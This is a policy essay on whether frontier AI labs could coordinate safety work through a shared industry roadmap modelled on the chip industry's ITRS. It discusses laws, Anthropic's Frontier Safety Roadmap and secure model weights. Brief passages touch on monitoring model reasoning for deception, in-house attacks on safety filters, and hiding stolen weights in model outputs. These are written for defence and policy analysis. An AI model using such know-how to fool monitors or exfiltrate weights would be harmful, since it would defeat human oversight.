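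Anthropic has promoted its own legislation. In June, Amodei announced a proposal on testing frontier models and promised to back it with substantial funds. In October, Politico published a different, confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

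The leaked bill suggests that Anthropic's public support for regulation is a poor guide to how much regulation it would accept. It would be very hard to prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent, given that Anthropic itself could not find compelling evidence of high biological risk after a large study. But a single national law could still help labs coordinate if it set the same strict requirement for all of them.

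The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is voluntary. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts are among the easier kinds of cooperation to defend under competition law. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so other labs cannot learn from the Paris Call whether Google, for example, will be careful with its next model.

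### Stronger promises or vaguer ones

A legal duty can turn a signal into a commitment by penalizing a lab that breaks its promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab with yearly sales of $10 billion could earn an extra $20 million by ignoring its framework and releasing a model early, and that it has a 50 percent chance of being caught. California could fine it at most $1 million for one violation, so the expected fine is at most $500,000. The European maximum for this lab is $300 million, so the expected fine there is at most $150 million. The Californian fine alone would not deter the lab, though a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine. The European fine could deter it if the lab expected the Commission to impose anything close to the maximum.

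SB 53 also makes labs' promises more believable to rivals. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab that falsely claims to have a safeguard risks a penalty.

But a lab can reduce its legal risk by making vaguer promises. If its filter stops 97 percent of dangerous requests, the lab has broken a promise to stop 99 percent, but probably not a promise of "adequate" protection. The chip roadmap was able to include many exact numbers partly because it carried a warning not to base legal claims on them.

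There are already signs of this problem. In February 2026 Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation and said the relevant wording was ambiguous. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which has a separate compliance document for regulators, dropped its promise to pause. Even a lab whose legal framework contains such a promise can remove it if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

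None of this proves that the laws weakened the promises. OpenAI's ambiguous wording predates SB 53, and Anthropic had been considering its change since early 2025. Laws also set a minimum, which matters most for companies that had promised little or nothing. The risk of vague promises is greatest where officials can punish a lab for breaking its promises but cannot reject promises that say too little, as in California.

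The European code deals with this better because it calls for risk levels that a lab can measure. It also calls for each lab to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The lab may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. These estimates are closer to a chip roadmap than anything in the labs' voluntary frameworks, but labs send them to the AI Office and can leave them out of the public summary.

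## Which safety problems could be worked on from a shared plan

A lab that develops a better test for dangerous abilities loses little if its rivals use the test too, but it may lose customers to them if it holds back a finished model. Chipmakers likewise shared research on lithography machines, which they all needed, but none of them would slow down to a three-year cycle.

### Sharing tools and holding back

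One way to sort safety problems is to ask what a lab loses if it does its part and its rivals do not.

A lab loses very little by sharing methods of testing for dangerous abilities. It can use a test on its own models whatever its rivals do, and the results mean more if other labs use the same test. The main difficulty is who pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good test costs $20 million to develop and is worth $10 million to each of five labs. No lab would pay for it alone, but if all five split the cost, each pays $4 million and comes out $6 million ahead. A lab that lets the other four pay, however, comes out $10 million ahead. SEMATECH dealt with this problem by charging its members.

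It is less clear whether a shared plan would work for protecting model weights against states. Labs could share the work of designing secure data centres, and all would gain, because a state that steals one lab's model can use it to compete with every lab. But researchers work more slowly inside a highly secure network, so a lab that moved into one alone would fall behind. The problem would be smaller if labs trusted one another. Anthropic notes in its policy that developers under a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as possible thieves.

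Monitoring models' reasoning is also a mixed case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second AI system can check this text for signs of deception. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly asked developers to track how well such monitoring works. Labs can share ways of measuring this. But suppose a new design lets a model reason in internal numbers instead of words and makes it a fifth cheaper to run. A lab that rejected the design to keep its model's reasoning readable would have higher costs than rivals that adopted it.

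Delaying a release mostly requires restraint. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic might wait even longer if Amodei is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei hopes that such examples will spread. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This could well spread practices whose recruiting benefits outweigh their burdens, but it is less likely to spread long delays.

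Even a delay depends partly on technical work that labs could share. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's new policy no longer requires the company to stay physically able to pause, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. Labs could agree on how quickly a shutdown must work, and test it, without agreeing on when to use it.

Shared tools can also make it easier for a lab to hold back. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab gained at most 2 by being hasty rather than careful. If better tools raised the payoff from care by more than 2, care would be the lab's best choice whatever its rival did.

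### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company's policy has required since February 2026, is the closest thing to a chip roadmap at an AI lab. It has dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure the models themselves do not cause harm) and policy. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It grades its own progress and has to discuss any missed goals in its risk reports.

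Anthropic says it publishes the goals because many of them require several departments to work together, and a public deadline helps bring that about. It also hopes other developers will borrow from the goals and publish their own.

The roadmap began with eight goals. By 19 October 2026 Anthropic had reported four as completed and retired one:

| Goal | First target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
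|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed, as were the follow-up projects |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Completed |
| Check that training follows the principles Anthropic has published for its models | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Build an in-house method for attacking its own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed |
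| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

On 2 April Anthropic announced the first two completed goals, both of which were preliminary steps. It had chosen and started two security projects and finished the report on customer data. It replaced the security goal with more detailed ones. A month later it decided not to set another goal on data, because it thought its other internal processes would keep that work moving.

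The in-house attack method has the clearest result. Anthropic's *Previous goals* compares it with the best outside submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The method won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the outside hackers had weeks or months. The result is impressive, but Anthropic designed, ran and graded the comparison.

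Other grades are looser. One follow-up project was a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, which was meant to include physical protection. Anthropic "broadly achieved" this goal, although it had put most of its effort into the computing side. It had also moved the deadline for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the longer list of security improvements. Anthropic says it tries not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. A change of priorities doesn't break that rule, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a goal changed because priorities did or because Anthropic couldn't meet it.

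The retired goal was the only one on alignment. Anthropic had kept its published principles up to date, but it had tested its arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it intended. It also stopped a routine check of its training data after finding nothing that existing reviews had missed. It is still considering a replacement, so alignment, one of the four areas, has no dated goal.

In October Anthropic added two policy goals. By 15 December it is to publish a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside labs. By 15 January it is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development, though it can also meet this goal by publishing an explanation of why it decided against one.

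GovAI thinks the roadmap makes it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic, and hopes that other labs will copy it. But it would have liked Anthropic to promise a minimum amount of staff or money for the goals.

### One author and sixteen months

| | ITRS | Frontier Safety Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1,288 experts for the 2005 edition, about half from chipmakers | Anthropic |
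| Units | Nanometres, volts, watts and many others | Mostly whether a project is finished |
| Dates | Targets for each of the next 15 years or so | Deadlines up to 16 months ahead at first |
| Unsolved problems | Red entries | Anthropic's confidence, in words such as "moderate" |
| Link to funding | Public and industry funders chose research by it | No minimum budget |
| Revision | Every two years, with partial updates in between | Whenever Anthropic decides, with 12 logged updates by October |

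The most important difference between the chip roadmap and Anthropic's is who writes them. A resist maker could object to a date in a working group before the chip roadmap came out, and could see afterwards what its customers and the makers of other parts had agreed to. A rival reading Anthropic's roadmap learns only what Anthropic hopes to do. Frequent revision makes sense for a company whose problems change every few months, but a supplier that needs two or three years to develop a product cannot plan around a roadmap that changes that often.

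One part of the roadmap works like a chip roadmap because it ties a forecast to a list of things that should be ready. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. The exception is the list of security improvements, which has a deadline of 1 July 2027. If the early forecast is right, these protections could arrive months too late.

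### What several labs have written together

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by the large AI companies, is the most obvious place for labs to write a joint roadmap. Its tasks include identifying good practices, supporting research and helping companies share information. It has made research grants through its AI Safety Fund since 2024, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information.

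The Frontier Model Forum has also worked on common tests. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes, for example, how a lab can compare a new model's scores with those of a model it has already tested. In February 2026 the forum published its first report on applying safety frameworks to a single danger, hacking. The forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that tests in English alone may underestimate a model, because some dangerous knowledge is in other languages. It also advises labs to test the model and the finished product separately, so that they can tell which one failed.

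The Frontier Model Forum's work is useful, and much of it resembles what SEMATECH's members did. But the forum mostly describes what labs already do, while the chip roadmap listed what firms would need in later years. The forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) also refers to an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biology, but the labs' own frameworks still define the danger differently.

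In 2025, more than 100 researchers from companies, universities and governments, including Americans and Chinese, met in Singapore and agreed on priorities for safety research. The resulting paper, the Singapore Consensus, sorts the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. It also points out that rivals can share an interest in some of this research, as competing aircraft makers do in aviation safety. But it does not set a date for each problem or specify who should solve it.

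*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies want to model the authority on FINRA, the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel its members. If the new authority could do the same, it could enforce shared standards as well as publish them, a power the chip roadmap's organisers never had.

### Who would play the suppliers

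Equipment makers relied on the chip roadmap because they sold to many chipmakers and needed years to develop a machine. The companies that sell chips and data-centre space to AI labs are in a similar position. Nvidia, which supplies many of the labs, could build stronger protection for model weights into its chips, but would have to start years before the labs needed it. Nvidia has already joined the labs in signing the White House accord.

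Cloud providers are already helping to build safeguards. Some businesses do not want Anthropic to keep records of how they use its models, but without records it is hard to detect misuse, such as an attacker using a stolen password. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Like a new generation of chips, the system needs parts from several companies. But Google also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so it may not want to share everything it learns as a supplier.

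Evaluators are more like the makers of measuring instruments. Johnson says that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture all have staff inside Anthropic. A date in a shared plan could help evaluators decide when to hire and train people. It matters less for companies that sell software filters, because they can improve their filters in months.

A shared roadmap would therefore be most useful for secure hardware and buildings, where suppliers have to start early.

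### An entry for weight security

A thief who breaks into a lab's computers still has to get the model out. A large model might take up 2 terabytes, and a lab can limit how much data leaves the secure area without a check. A roadmap entry could look like this, with invented numbers:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked data that can leave each day | 100 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes | 1 gigabyte |
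| Time needed to smuggle out the model | 20 days | 200 days | 2,000 days |
| Maximum slowdown of research | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Status | Solution exists | Companies are working on one | No known solution |

The limit on slowdown is necessary because a lab could otherwise meet the target by disconnecting its computers. It works like the chip planners' limit on the cost of processing a wafer.

A popular model sends out huge amounts of text, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in it. One remedy is to check that each answer came from the model. An answer that the checker can reproduce has little room for hidden data. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, mainly to detect tampering, and has run it on real traffic.

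A chipmaker could use this entry to work out how fast its hardware must check answers, and a cloud provider could use it to design the gateway that all traffic must pass through. An evaluator could test the result by placing a 2-terabyte dummy file on a lab's servers and giving a team of hackers 30 days to try to extract it. To meet the 2028 target, the lab would have to stop them from extracting more than 300 gigabytes.

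GovAI reports Karnofsky's view that the highest of RAND's five security levels is not yet possible, so a red mark for that level is realistic. If a roadmap marked it red for 2030, a public funder would have a reason to pay for the research now.

The entry covers only one kind of theft. It leaves out, for example, an employee carrying out a disk or a spy stealing the training methods instead of the weights. A full roadmap would need many such entries.

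### Safety has no nanometre

No single number in AI determines how good all the safeguards have to be, and critics could object to a shared plan on that ground. The chip roadmap did not rely on a single measure either, and its editors gave up the single node number in 2005. But many of its requirements followed from line width, since narrower lines needed thinner resist and more exact alignment.

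Unlike silicon, attackers adapt, so a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks in January might stop far fewer in June even if nobody changes it. Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Labs could still set a target for a filter, but they would have to keep retesting it with new attacks.

The objection is strongest for alignment, where there is no agreed unit for measuring how safe a model's goals are. A roadmap that left alignment out could do harm if funders followed it too closely. University researchers had trouble finding money for ideas that did not fit the chip roadmap, and alignment researchers could have the same trouble.

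### Labs have secrets to keep

A roadmap can specify a result and leave the method open, as the chip roadmap did, so it is less of a problem if labs refuse to reveal their methods to rivals. Sharing test methods is also one of the easier kinds of cooperation to defend under competition law.

Security is different because attackers can read the roadmap too. A red entry for chip insulators attracted researchers, but one for the security of model weights could also show spies where labs are weakest. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap for this reason and gives the full version to its full-time staff. Labs could likewise publish a joint roadmap with some details removed and show the full version only to approved suppliers. But small companies and universities, which were among those with the most to gain from an open chip roadmap, would then learn less.

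### Safety research that speeds up AI

Shared safety research may also make AI more powerful. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. Better safeguards can also let a lab release a powerful model sooner. A system like Anthropic's for attacking its own filters would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it.

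Sharing some kinds of safety work could speed up AI, which is a good reason to choose carefully what to share. Securing model weights is among the safest choices, because it usually slows research down. Tests are riskier, since a lab can use them as targets when it trains a model. Research on making models do what people want carries the most risk of speeding up AI, but it may also be the research that labs need most.
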